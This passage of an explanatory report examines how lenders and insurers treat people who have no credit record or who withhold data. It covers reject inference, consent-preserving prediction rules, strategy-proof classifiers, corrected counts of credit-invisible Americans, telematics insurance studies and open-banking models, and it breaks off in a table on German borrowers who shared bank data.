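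The gap shows that accepted borrowers can be a very misleading sample of applicants, but selection can't explain all of it. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the combined default rate for accepted and rejected applicants would have been only 58%. The random sample must also have differed in some other way, perhaps because Monedo collected it at a different time. If anything, the figures suggest that the lender was right to reject many applicants, but a lender can't tell from ordinary lending data which rejections were mistakes.

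Lenders who won't make random loans can instead guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. One simple version labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter. If a lender has been rejecting people for having blank files, this turns its past decisions into false evidence that blank files lead to default. Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious method that assigns outcomes to only some rejected applicants, leaving out those who differ most from accepted ones. They still concluded that reject inference had only modest potential to improve scoring. Correcting how the lender tests its model helped more, and they estimated that using a corrected test to choose how many applicants to accept could raise profit by about 8%.

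Sometimes the outcome exists but the lender does not have it, for instance because the applicant borrowed elsewhere. Choosing carefully which of these outcomes to look up helps. In Mansouri's tests on loans with known repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when the method chose the cases, compared with 16% when the cases were chosen at random.

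### Protected User Consent

Leemann and colleagues try to remove the penalty while still letting the insurer use the data that people agree to share. Their starting point is a rule they call the Availability Inference Restriction, which has two parts. The prediction for a person who withholds the optional data must be a function of their base features alone, which can be written g(b). This function must also be no more accurate for refusers than the best model trained on everyone's base features, f\*(b):

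error of g among refusers ≥ error of f\* among refusers

The second part closes a loophole. An insurer could fit a separate formula to refusers that takes only state and plan as inputs and predicts $64,000 for a basic plan in New South Wales. The formula would never use the blank as an input, but its predictions would still reflect what refusers cost. A model that predicts refusers' costs better than the base features allow must be using something the refusers did not agree to reveal.

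Among all the models that obey the rule, the most accurate one satisfies what the researchers call Protected User Consent. For predictions judged by squared error, its formula is

f(b, blank) = E[Y | b]

f(b, z) = E[Y | b, shared, z]

Here z is the value of the optional record. A refuser gets the average for everyone with the same base features, including those who shared, while a sharer gets the best prediction from the data they provided. The first line sets the opt-out penalty, as this report defines it, to zero. This is a form of neutral treatment, which some insurance laws also require.

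The researchers get ordinary software to follow the formula by changing the training data. They keep every sharer's row and add a copy of it with the optional value erased. In the insurance example, the rows for basic plans in New South Wales become:

| Row | Fitness score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sharer | 87% | $3,000 |
| Copy of that sharer | blank | $3,000 |
| Sharer | 92% | $5,000 |
| Copy of that sharer | blank | $5,000 |
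| Refuser | blank | $64,000 |

The average cost in the three blank rows is now $24,000, so the model learns to predict that amount for anyone who refuses to share their score. The rows with scores have not changed, and neither have the predictions for people who share theirs.

With several optional values, the training data needs a copy of each person's row for every combination they might have withheld, so someone who shared three needs eight rows in total. This made the datasets in the experiments between 2.2 and 7.9 times larger. To save computation, another version keeps the dataset at its original size by drawing rows at random, favouring people who shared more, then erasing each optional value with probability one half. A customer who shares a fitness score but withholds a blood test is compared with everyone who shared the same score, whether or not they took the test.

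The formula can leave an insurer short of money, which the paper's accuracy guarantees do not capture. If the insurer used it for the 100 drivers, it would charge the 50 refusers $1,000 each and the sharers what they cost, raising $95,000 to cover costs of $100,000. To break even, it would have to add $50 to every policy, including those of careful sharers, whose costs the formula predicts correctly.

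### What the experiments measured

The researchers tested the method on eight datasets. One of them, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict whether they would reoffend within two years, and the optional value was the number of previous offences. In a diabetes dataset of 768 women, the optional value was a glucose measurement. The table shows how often people with a missing value got a favourable prediction, and how often the model was wrong across all people.

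| Measure | Base features only | Ordinary model | Protected User Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: favourable predictions when the value is missing | 51.2% | 32.9% | 51.3% |
| COMPAS: errors, some values withheld | 42.9% | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| COMPAS: errors, values shared only when it helps | 42.9% | 36.7% | 40.9% |
| Diabetes: favourable predictions when the value is missing | 60.3% | 45.2% | 61.2% |
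| Diabetes: errors, some values withheld | 29.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Diabetes: errors, values shared only when it helps | 29.3% | 23.4% | 26.6% |

On COMPAS, the ordinary model removed more than a third of the favourable predictions that people with a missing value would have received from their base features alone, and the fix restored them. On all eight datasets, the fix eliminated the penalty or turned it into a small advantage. The largest advantage was 3.8%, in a test on California house prices.

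The fix lowered accuracy by about one percentage point when people withheld values with some randomness. The loss rose to 3.2 points on the diabetes data and 4.2 points on COMPAS when people shared only if it helped them. This makes sense because a missing value reveals the most when everyone with a bad record hides it, and the fix prevents the model from using that information. In the partly random COMPAS test, the error rate for people who shared their data was 36.9% with the fix and 36.8% without it, so nearly all the lost accuracy was in predictions about people who withheld theirs.

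These results are weak evidence of the size of real penalties, because the researchers simulated the missing values in six of the eight datasets. They used an S-shaped curve that gave an average value a 50% chance of going missing and an unfavourable value a higher chance. A steeper curve would have made blanks more informative and the penalty larger.

The two datasets with natural gaps describe a water treatment plant and horses with colic, not people. In the water treatment data, the penalty was smaller than its margin of error. In the horse data, which contains 368 records, horses with no recorded description of their abdominal fluid got a favourable prediction 1.2% of the time, compared with 6.4% when the prediction was made from base features. Even the dataset labelled "insurance" was used to predict weekly working hours, not claims.

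The fix also needs a model flexible enough to learn a separate average for blanks. When the researchers limited their trees to four levels of questions, the ordinary model's COMPAS penalty grew to 38 percentage points. Under the same limit, the fix overcorrected, giving people with missing values predictions 14 points more favourable than their base features justified. A lender that uses a very simple model so that it can explain its decisions could have the same problem.

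A bigger obstacle for lenders is that the copied rows need known outcomes. The formula uses the average outcome for everyone with the same base features, but a lender knows how loans turned out only for the people it accepted. It could apply the method to those loans and still carry over its old mistakes about everyone it rejected. Leemann and colleagues set this problem aside, which is reasonable for an insurer that covers both people who share their data and people who refuse.

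### Classifiers that make hiding pointless

Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, start from the opposite worry, that people will hide bad records to get favorable decisions they don't deserve. Their example is a US college that accepts either of two admissions tests, the SAT or the ACT. The college can't tell applicants who took only one test from those who took both and reported only the better result.

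Each score is either high or low, and the college has no other information. The eight kinds of applicant in the table are equally common. The second column gives the share of each kind that the college should admit.

| Scores the applicant has | Ought to be admitted | Best rule if everyone reports honestly | Best rule if people hide scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT high, ACT high | 90% | accept | accept |
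| SAT high, ACT low | 70% | accept | accept |
| SAT low, ACT high | 30% | reject | reject |
| SAT low, ACT low | 10% | reject | reject |
| SAT high only | 60% | accept | accept |
| ACT high only | 60% | accept | reject |
| SAT low only | 20% | reject | reject |
| ACT low only | 20% | reject | reject |

If everyone reports honestly, the college should accept anyone with a better than even chance of deserving a place, and its decisions will be wrong for 25% of applicants. But an applicant with a low SAT score and a high ACT score can hide the SAT score and get in. If all such applicants do this, the error rate rises to 30%. The college can reduce it to 27.5% by rejecting everyone who reports only a high ACT score.

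The researchers call this rule a truthful classifier, meaning that an applicant can never turn a rejection into an acceptance by deleting a score. Here, the rule accepts anyone who shows a high SAT score and ignores the ACT. It therefore rejects everyone who really took only the ACT and did well, even though most of them merit a place.

The paper describes three ways to build such classifiers from data. The first finds the rule with the fewest errors when the college knows exactly how common each kind of applicant is, but it works poorly with many fields. The second combines several simple tests, each requiring a particular set of records, and accepts anyone who passes at least one. The third is a version of logistic regression, a standard scoring formula, in which every reported fact adds points or leaves the total unchanged. A blank adds nothing, so hiding a fact never raises the score.

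Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested these methods on credit data from four countries, after randomly removing 20% of the values to represent data missing for innocent reasons. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. On the Taiwanese data, ordinary logistic regression with imputed values was right 69.7% of the time when applicants reported everything, but only 50.1% when they hid whatever hurt them. The points-only version was right 66.7% of the time in both cases. On the Australian data, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 72.3%, while the points-only version's stayed at 80.5%.

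These comparisons assume that every applicant knows the model exactly and finds the best combination of facts to hide. Few real borrowers could do that, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The comparisons still show that applicants can game imputation when the filled-in value is favourable, because anyone with a worse value gains by leaving the field blank.

### Why one model cannot do both

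To ensure that nobody gains by withholding a record, a model must give a blank a result no better than the worst possible record would get. Otherwise, the person with the worst record would withhold it. Under Protected User Consent, a blank gets the average result. The worst and average results are the same only if the record makes no difference to the prediction, in which case there is no reason to collect it. Yes-or-no decisions can sometimes meet both requirements, because the worst and average results may fall on the same side of the cut-off.

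In the college example, Protected User Consent would score an applicant who reports only a high ACT using the data for everyone with a high ACT. Since 60% of that group merit a place, it would accept the applicant, however many people hid a low SAT. An ordinary model retrained on the applications that came in would start to reject such applicants, because only 45% of those reporting just a high ACT merited a place.

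Protected User Consent therefore protects people who have no record or want to keep it private, but it also benefits people with something to hide. A truthful classifier protects the decision-maker from being misled and assures people that disclosing will not count against them. It does this by treating silence the way unraveling would otherwise lead decision-makers to treat it. Leemann and colleagues object that such a system in effect forces people to share, and that a decision-maker who wants this should make the record compulsory.

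Krishnaswamy and colleagues concede that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, much as immigrants with no credit history can't get a credit card. They argue that some of this harm is inevitable, because if applicants with no records could be accepted, anyone could be accepted by hiding theirs. That is true only when people can hide their records unnoticed. They can do so with driving data but usually not with credit files, so the case for using truthful classifiers on credit files is weak. Protected User Consent would suit credit files better in principle, but lenders lack the outcome data it needs.

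### Ways to soften the conflict

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) gives a general way to describe situations like the college's, in which people can withhold evidence but not fabricate it. It relies on a ranking of who can imitate whom. An applicant with both scores can pass for someone who took only the ACT, but the reverse is impossible. If the testing company confirmed who had taken the SAT, applicants with both scores could no longer do this, and the college could return to the rule with a 25% error rate. However, applicants would lose some privacy, since they would have to reveal whether a record exists.

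A model can also rely less on fields that are often blank. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) trains decision trees to use a field mainly when other answers suggest that it will be filled in. This works if blanks follow a pattern the model can observe, such as age, but works poorly if they depend on something it cannot observe, as is usually the case with people who refuse. According to the paper, the trees may also predict less accurately than models with missing-value indicators when blanks help predict the outcome, so a company that cares only about accuracy has little reason to adopt them.

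Some institutions promise neutrality instead. When Dartmouth College made test scores optional in 2020, it said it would review applications "without second-guessing the omission or presence of a testing element". *Test-Optional Admissions* (2023), an economic model of such policies, represents this kind of promise as a rule under which the college replaces a missing score with the average score of similar applicants, as if the decision not to submit carried no information.

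The score depends on which applicants count as similar. The college could average over everyone, over applicants with the same grades, or over applicants with the same grades and background. Each choice is neutral in its own way, but they can give different scores. Protected User Consent leaves the same choice open, because its formula takes the list of base features as given. An insurer could follow the formula exactly and still make refusing tracking almost useless as protection, by adding shopping habits and phone data to the list until the prediction for a careless driver who refuses came close to $1,200.

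## People with no credit history

A person who has never borrowed has no bad loans to hide. If lenders still treat that person worse, either an empty credit file predicts default or lenders know too little to tell which applicants will repay. There is evidence for both explanations, but the estimate of how many people are affected needs correcting first.

### Counting people without a score

The CFPB cannot count credit invisible people directly, so it subtracts the number of people with a credit record from the Census Bureau's figure for the adult population. It therefore counts people as credit invisible if they have a record that is missing from its data.

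Besides the missing student-loan, collections and closed-account records, Kambara found a smaller error with the opposite effect. The CFPB had counted files containing only inquiries (lenders' requests to see a file) as credit records. Correcting that alone would have raised the 2010 estimate to 12.0%. With both corrections, the number of credit-invisible adults was 13.5 million in 2010 and fell to 7.0 million by 2020.

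| Share of US adults | 2010, first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record too old to score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Record with too little in it to score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Scored record | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

Few of the people who left the invisible category in the correction had a score. Most had an unscored record, meaning one too short or too old for a standard model to use. The correction lowered the estimated share of adults without a score in 2010 from 19.3% to 18.5%.

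About 32 million US adults had no credit score in 2020, and nearly half of them had a credit record with no recent activity. According to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025), a FICO credit score requires one account at least six months old and one that a lender has reported on in the past six months. A retired couple who paid off their mortgage years ago and now use only cash may not meet these requirements, even after decades of reliable repayment.

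People who work on access to credit reacted differently to the correction. American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* quotes Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association, who compared the number of credit invisible people to the number with a fear of flying and suggested handling them case by case. Jennifer Tescher, who runs the Financial Health Network, thought the unscored group now deserved more attention because it was larger than anyone had realised. Chen's argument works for the 7 million people with no record, but it doesn't address the 25 million others whose records also produce no score.

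Some published counts are much higher because their definitions are looser. Goldman (2025), writing for the credit bureau Equifax, counts 76 million Americans with a thin credit file or none. That figure includes anyone with four or fewer accounts, and many of those people must have scores.

### Who they are

The familiar figures on age, income and race come from the original study, Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara's *Data Point* (2015), so they are based on the uncorrected data. The table gives the main figures, as summarised by the CFPB and JD Supra, a legal news service.

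| Group (2010, uncorrected data) | No credit record | Unscored record |
|---|---|---|
| Black adults | about 15% | 13% |
| Hispanic adults | about 15% | 12% |
| White adults | 9% | 7% |
| Adults in low-income neighbourhoods | almost 30% | 15% |
| Adults in upper-income neighbourhoods | 4% | 5% |

Kambara's correction did not break the new totals down by group. The records missing from the old data probably did not belong to a random sample of adults. People whose only debt is a deferred student loan are mostly young, for example, and people whose files hold only collections are probably poorer than average. The true gaps may therefore be smaller than the first column shows and larger than the second column shows. Adding the two columns gives a more reliable comparison, because the national total barely changed. On that basis, about 28% of Black adults, 27% of Hispanic adults and 16% of White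 adults had no score.

JD Supra reports that more than 10 million of the original 26 million invisible adults were under 25. That number can't simply be carried over to the corrected total, since it would make up three-quarters of it. The general link between youth and having no credit record is more secure. PYMNTS's *Consumer Finance Background Impacts How People Establish Credit Histories* describes a later CFPB study, also from before the correction, in which almost 80% of people who acquired a credit record did so before they turned 25, most often by getting a credit card. For many people, having no record is a temporary part of early adulthood. It can also affect recent immigrants and people recently widowed or divorced.

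### What a missing score predicted in Germany

*On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) gives unusually direct evidence on whether people without a credit score repay less often. It studies a German online furniture shop that sent out goods before customers paid. Customers had 14 days to pay the invoice, and those who didn't received three reminders. If they still didn't pay, the shop passed the debt to a collection agency, and the researchers counted this as a default.

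The data cover 270,399 purchases made between October 2015 and December 2016, all for more than €100, the amount above which the shop requested a credit bureau score. The bureau had no score for 15,580 of these purchases, or 6%, because it knew too little about the customer's credit history. About 2.5% of purchases without a score ended in default, compared with 0.9% of the rest.

A missing score did predict risk. Unscored customers defaulted slightly more often than the worst-scoring fifth of scored customers (2.1%) and slightly less often than the worst-scoring tenth (2.7%). A lender that put them near the bottom of the scale, as Fannie Mae's fee schedule does with unscored American home buyers, would have been roughly right about the group's average risk but wrong about most of its members, since more than 97% of them paid.

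The comparison does not show how large a penalty the missing score would justify, because it doesn't adjust for base features such as age. The unscored customers were younger, with an average age of 38 against 45, although the bureau knew the ages of only 555 of them. Age might explain some of the extra risk.

The shop had also screened these customers before they entered the study. A separate bureau had checked that they existed and had no recent bankruptcy, and the shop didn't let anyone pay by invoice if it predicted a default risk above 10%. The default figures exclude the customers it turned away, so they probably understate the risk among everyone who applied.

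Screening was especially severe for large orders. In the six weeks before 19 October 2015, the shop offered payment by invoice to 32% of customers in the lowest-scoring third, but to only 10% of those without a score. These were mostly new customers spending more than €1,100. To choose among the unscored customers, the shop used an address score, which rated people by the average creditworthiness of their area. This is statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by a group average for lack of information about them. The address score worked badly, and 11.65% of the unscored customers the shop accepted defaulted.

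From that date the shop also used each customer's "digital footprint", ten facts that a website can collect at almost no cost, such as device, email provider and time of purchase. The default rate among accepted customers without a score fell to 6.44%. The share of unscored customers who could pay by invoice stayed at about 10%, so the new data changed which of them got credit without increasing how many did. Berg and colleagues argue that without the new data this group would probably have got no credit at all, because the shop said it could not sustain the earlier losses.

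### Customers who blocked tracking

One of the ten facts was whether the customer's browser had a do-not-track setting switched on. About 14% of customers used the setting, which also hid from the shop their device, their operating system and how they reached the site, such as through a paid advertisement or a search result.

| Default rate | Customers with a bureau score | Customers without a score |
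|---|---|---|
| Do-not-track setting on | 0.88% | 2.28% |
| Do-not-track setting off | 0.94% | 2.52% |
| Visible desktop computer | 0.74% | 2.16% |
| Visible mobile phone | 2.14% | 6.21% |
| Typing error in email address | 5.09% | 12.24% |

Customers who blocked tracking defaulted no more often than those who didn't. Among scored customers, their default rate was 0.06 percentage points lower, a difference that is not statistically significant. The sample is large enough to make a sizeable hidden risk unlikely, with a rough 95% range from 0.17 points lower to 0.05 points higher. Among customers without a score, the range is much wider, from about 0.9 points lower to 0.5 points higher, so the evidence that blocking was harmless is weaker for them.

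For this shop, a model that assumed average risk for every customer with a hidden device would have been accurate, overestimating their risk only slightly. These customers were somewhat riskier than visible desktop users and much safer than visible phone users, as one would expect of an ordinary mix of the two. A model that assumed the worst about them would have overestimated their risk by more than a factor of two.

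Lacking a credit score and blocking tracking therefore had opposite implications in the same shop. A score takes years of borrowing to build, so lacking one is tied to age and experience with debt. Changing a browser setting takes one action, which customers may have taken months or years before the purchase and probably for reasons unrelated to this seller. Unraveling requires people to know that a record matters and to withhold it when it is bad, but few furniture buyers would have guessed that their choice of phone affected how they could pay.

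That could change if lenders openly rewarded people for being trackable. Customers with good footprints would then have a reason to switch the setting off, and those who left it on might become riskier as a group. Berg and colleagues warn more generally that people may change their online behaviour once they know lenders are watching it. Their result also comes from one retailer in one country a decade ago, with debts that averaged about €320 and fell due within weeks. It is good evidence that people who refuse tracking are not necessarily worse credit risks, but it doesn't show that refusing is harmless when someone applies for a mortgage.

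### Why thin files produce noisy scores

Even if a lender knows the average risk of people with little credit history, it still has trouble telling the safer borrowers from the riskier ones. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise*, measured this problem with the credit records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. To see whether rejected mortgage applicants would have been good borrowers, they looked at how the applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans and credit cards.

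The main measure of accuracy here is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Guessing would give 50% and perfect prediction 100%. The VantageScore 3.0 credit score achieved 72% for mortgage applicants with one or two accounts on file and 85% for those with 10 to 14.

A careful lender responds to a noisy score by giving it less weight and relying more on the average for similar applicants. With a single score, Blattner and Nelson's formula for the lender's best estimate simplifies to

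estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

w = V / (V + N)

Here V is the variance of true reliability among applicants in the group, and N is the variance of the noise in the score. As N grows, w shrinks and the applicant's own score counts for less.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a lender rates reliability on the same scale as credit scores. Applicants deserve a score of 640 on average, with a standard deviation of 50 points, and the lender approves anyone it estimates at 680 or above. An applicant who deserves 700 should be approved, but their chance of approval depends on how much information is in their file.

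| | Thick file | Thin file |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the score | 25 points | 50 points |
| Weight on the applicant's own score | 80% | 50% |
| Score needed for approval | 690 | 720 |
| Chance that the applicant who deserves 700 is approved | 66% | 34% |

The thin file hurts this applicant in two ways. It makes the score more likely to be wrong, and the lender, knowing this, requires a higher score. Even if a score of 700 were exactly right, the lender would estimate the applicant's true score at 670 and refuse the application.

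Noise can help some applicants with thin files. If the cut-off were 600, an applicant who deserved 580 and scored 580 would fail with a thick file, at an estimate of 592, but pass with a thin one, at 610. The formula's errors also cancel out across the group, so thin-file applicants do not look worse on average. Noise hurts them as a group when the cut-off is above the group's average. In the example, 19% of applicants with thick files pass, compared with 13% of those with thin files, although the two groups are equally reliable.

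Blattner and Nelson tried several scoring algorithms, including machine-learning models with 219 facts about each applicant. Scores were less accurate for low-income applicants and for those from racial or ethnic minorities. Training separate models for each group or giving the smaller groups more weight barely changed the gap. About half of it arose because these applicants more often had thin files, past defaults or only a few types of account. In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Laura Blattner said that a default several years ago "may not tell much about the future" of a person with little else on file.

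The researchers also built a model of the mortgage market to estimate the effects of the noise. It predicts that if scores were as accurate for minority applicants as for others, their approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the gain would come from fewer rejections of people who deserved a loan. For low-income applicants, however, approvals would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders would also reject some borrowers they now approve by mistake. These estimates are less certain than the measured difference in accuracy because they assume that risks follow a bell curve and that lenders compete strongly.

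Noise can also perpetuate itself, because an applicant wrongly refused a loan cannot use it to build a fuller credit history. Blattner suggested that banks lend to some people with low scores to see who repays. This resembles the costly random loans that Monedo made in Spain.

### Whether other data can fill the gap

Alternative data is information that credit reports do not usually contain. The Federal Reserve thinks the most promising kind for consumer lending is financial data, especially cash flow (the money going in and out of a bank account). Several elements of cash-flow data resemble parts of a credit score. For example, overdrafts can stand in for late payments, and the age of a bank account can stand in for the length of a credit history. A person who has never borrowed can have years of these bank records.

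Lenders have long studied bank statements for mortgages and business loans, but reviewing them by hand costs too much for small loans. The Federal Reserve calculates that a $500 loan repaid in three instalments at an annual rate of 36% earns the lender only $30.30. Automated models make the review cheap enough to be worthwhile. In September 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr argued that cash-flow data could widen access for people with thin or poor credit histories, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Governor Points Lenders Toward Second-Chance Borrowers*.

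Rent and utility payments also have an obvious connection to repaying debt. *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data* (Kesari and Verstraete, 2025) contrasts them with some signals that lenders now feed to machine-learning models, such as how fast an applicant scrolls through a web page or how many friends they have on social media. US law often requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and an overdraft is far easier to explain than a scrolling speed. But Kesari and Verstraete warn against trusting a signal just because its link to repayment sounds plausible. They want regulators to test whether it predicts repayment, and whether people who learn to manipulate it end up with loans they can't repay.

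In the German data, even odd signals seemed to work for people without a score. Berg and colleagues built a model using only the digital footprint and tested it on purchases they had not used to build it. The model ranked unscored customers correctly 68.4% of the time. It did so 68.8% of the time for scored customers, about the same as the bureau score. The footprint also contained information that the bureau score lacked.

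Other new data may add much less. Blattner and Nelson gave their models records of payday loans, which traditional bureaus often miss, and found that the accuracy gap between groups did not shrink. People who use expensive short-term credit may already have poor records at the traditional bureaus, in which case the payday loan data mostly duplicates negative information already there.

Some scoring models score more people without using any new data. The Progressive Policy Institute (2017), a US think tank, pointed out that VantageScore had dropped FICO's minimum requirements and would score very thin and very old files. A lender would have to open the full credit report to see how little data such a score was based on. Newer FICO and VantageScore models that use rent payments or bank data have more evidence about a borrower, but those that merely accept thinner files leave the same uncertainty.

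Hiding the uncertainty can help a good applicant. In the earlier example, a lender that couldn't tell thin files from thick ones might require a score of 690 from everyone. The thin-file applicant who deserved 700 would then have a 58% chance of approval instead of 34%. But the lender would also approve more people who didn't deserve it, which would give it a reason to check how thick each file was.

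### A new record to lack

Alternative data helps only people who have some. People without a credit record are more likely to lack a bank account, and Kambara cites an official estimate that 5.4% of US households had none in 2019. An adult who lives with relatives may have no rent or utility bills in their own name.

Sharing bank account data can also hurt applicants. The Federal Reserve cites a 2022 survey in which 46% of financially vulnerable households with a checking account had paid fees for overdrafts or bounced payments, compared with 4% of financially healthy households. Many people who most need a small loan would be sharing a record of the problems a cash-flow model looks for. Applicants may also refuse to share their account data, which raises separate questions about consent.

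Lenders have little reason to limit the new data to applicants without a score. *Ask the Expert* (Lee, 2026), a marketing article for the credit bureau Experian, promotes the company's alternative database as a way to tell apart two applicants with the same traditional score. The database covers about one in five people who actively use credit. The rest have no record in it, including people with ordinary credit files.

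How lenders will interpret missing data depends partly on whether the applicant could have provided it. Dye's model of disclosure fits credit files poorly because applicants can rarely hide them, but it fits bank data well because lenders usually get that data only if the applicant agrees to connect an account. Without it, the lender cannot tell whether the applicant has no account, dislikes sharing or is concealing overdrafts, so the penalty for not sharing is likely to grow as more applicants share. Someone who has always paid in cash could lack both a credit file and bank data, but only the missing bank data would give the lender grounds for suspicion.

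## People who refuse to share data with lenders and insurers

A driver who declines a tracking app, or a borrower who won't connect a bank account, often has a good record and prefers to keep it private. They can still end up paying more, even if nobody's behaviour changes, because when low-risk customers share their data, the remaining group is riskier on average, as in the five-borrower example.

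Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers it can't tell apart. They cost it an average of $1,000 a year each, and it charges them all $1,000. (The numbers are invented and ignore overheads.) The insurer then offers tracking, and each driver who accepts pays what they individually cost the insurer. Drivers join in three waves as word of the savings spreads, and nobody changes how they drive.

| Stage | Drivers still refusing | Price that covers their costs | Advertised discount for the first wave |
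|---|---|---|---|
| Before tracking | 1,000 | $1,000 | none |
| 200 drivers who cost $800 join | 800 | $1,050 | 24% |
| 200 drivers who cost $900 join | 600 | $1,100 | 27% |
| 300 drivers who cost $1,000 join | 300 | $1,200 | 33% |

The first wave pays $800 throughout, so its advertised discount grows only because the standard price rises. The third wave gives up its privacy and only gets back to the $1,000 it paid at the start. By the end, refusers pay $200 more than their base features predict, although the insurer never announced a surcharge.

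Insurers see the same arithmetic as fair. InsuranceNewsNet's *Understanding telematics* argues that tracking stops low-risk drivers from covering the costs of high-risk ones. This is true in the example, where the safest 200 drivers used to overpay by $200 a year. The argument is strongest for people whose base features are misleading, such as a careful 19-year-old who pays for other teenagers' accidents. It is a weaker justification for charging $1,200 to a careful driver who refuses tracking because they dislike being watched.

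### Tracked drivers in the United States

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a large US car insurer, using records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. The insurer invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. Those who agreed got a small immediate discount, and the insurer later adjusted their premiums based on how they drove. Around 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme.

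In their first six months, monitored drivers made 0.014 fewer claims each than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics, compared with an average of about 0.05. After the device came out of the car, their claims rose by 0.009 relative to everyone else's, so about 64% of the gap came from driving more carefully while monitored. The remaining 0.005 arose because safer drivers had been more likely to sign up. Allowing for the days when the device was not in use, the researchers estimate that monitoring made the same drivers about 30% safer.

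Refusers are more expensive to insure only because of selection, meaning that safer drivers are more likely to accept tracking. When a tracked driver slows down, their own claims fall, but the refusers' costs don't change. An insurer that attributed the whole gap in claims between tracked drivers and refusers to the refusers' higher risk would overstate the difference in risk almost threefold.

Based on these figures, if 15% of drivers share their data, the rest make about 1.5% more claims than the average for people with their characteristics. An accurate penalty would then be roughly $6 on the average six-month liability premium of $380. It would rise to $19 if half of drivers shared and $34 if 90% did, assuming the gap between the two groups stayed the same.

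Jin and Vasserman report that the insurer did not raise the price for unmonitored drivers, and they checked that monitored and unmonitored customers faced the same price before monitoring discounts. The insurer mainly wanted to appease state regulators who disliked any increase. Competition also discouraged a surcharge, because drivers could move to a rival. In the three states the researchers studied most closely, no other insurer offered tracking until the second half of 2016. Drivers who refuse tracking may have less protection in a market where every insurer offers it.

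Refusers were also far from the worst drivers. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of monitored drivers were about 60% safer than the unmonitored group, but the worst-scoring fifth were about 40% riskier. Of the drivers who started the programme, 27% dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. The dropouts made slightly fewer claims than people who had never signed up, even though leaving at that point looks like hiding bad news.

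The researchers estimate that the average customer would have needed $93 to make up for being monitored. That figure includes privacy concerns, hassle, the effort of driving carefully and any misunderstanding of the offer, which the data can't separate. This reluctance kept enough safe drivers in the unmonitored group to prevent unraveling.

The study supports part of the insurers' case. By its estimate, the programme produced a combined gain for customers and the firm of $13.30 per driver per year, or 1.7% of the premium. However, 64% of that gain came from safer driving during monitoring, so at most 36% came from matching prices to risk.

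### When sharing bank data leaves everyone worse off

Open banking lets customers tell their bank to pass their account data to another company, such as a rival lender. By October 2021, governments in about 80 countries had taken steps to promote it, mostly in the hope of increasing competition. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) shows that it can instead reduce competition, even when sharing is voluntary.

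Their model has one traditional bank and one online lender, or fintech. Some borrowers always repay and the others never do. Each lender runs its own test, which passes every reliable borrower and catches some of the unreliable ones. At first the bank's test is better because the bank can see its customers' accounts. When a borrower shares that data with the fintech, the fintech's test becomes better because its software is superior.

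The lender with the weaker test sometimes wins a customer only because its rival spotted something wrong, a problem known as the winner's curse. To protect itself, it makes no offer to some applicants who pass its test, which lets its rival charge more. Interest rates therefore depend on the gap between the two tests as well as on their quality. Competition weakens if sharing turns the bank's small lead into a big lead for the fintech.

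Some borrowers in the model refuse to share on principle, and the rest share if it benefits them. The table applies the paper's formulas to a market where 90% of borrowers are reliable. The other figures come from one of the paper's examples: the bank catches 40% of unreliable borrowers, the fintech catches 35% without bank data and 80% with it, and no lender can charge more than 36%. Lenders' cost of funds is set at zero.

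| Average rate for a reliable borrower who... | Before open banking | If 50% refuse on principle | If 2% refuse on principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| shares bank data | not possible | 0% | 10.4% |
| does not share | 9.8% | 19.0% | 36.0% |

When half of borrowers refuse on principle to share their data, the unreliable borrowers in the other half refuse too, because lenders can't tell them apart from the many reliable people who refuse. Everyone who shares is therefore reliable, and lenders compete for these borrowers until they make no profit on them. People who refuse pay almost twice as much as before.

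When only 2% refuse on principle, refusing makes a person look like an unreliable borrower. Most unreliable borrowers therefore share their data and hope that the fintech's test fails to identify them. The people who share are then almost as mixed a group as the whole market was before open banking, and the fintech has a large advantage over the bank in competing for them. They pay more than they did before, but any of them who refused would pay far more still.

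Sharers lose only if the fintech's lead after sharing is larger than the bank's lead was before it, and very few people refuse on principle (no more than about 3%, with the numbers in the table). The result also depends on one fintech being dominant. If several have similar abilities, at least some borrowers gain. In the model, reliable borrowers who refuse on principle at best keep the same rate.

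Dosis and Lashkar (2025) used a different model, in which a bank sorts borrowers by asking for collateral, and also found that giving a fintech full access to borrowers' data could reduce welfare.

### Borrowers who shared in Germany

Real borrowers have mostly been much more reluctant to share than the pessimistic case requires. In *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing*, Nam analysed 2.3 million loan applications made between 2018 and 2022 to Auxmoney, a large German online lending platform. Applicants could choose to share four months of bank transactions, and the platform told them that this might lower their interest rate but could also raise it or lead to a rejection. Only 8% shared on their first application, but by the end of the period, applicants were sharing data in more than 25% of all applications.

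Nam compared people who shared their data with people who did not. The people compared had similar ages, incomes and credit scores, and had applied in the same year through the same channel. The table shows the differences in percentage points. The default figures cover only loans with available repayment records.

| Credit score group | Approval rate | Interest rate | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
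| Best | +1.5 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
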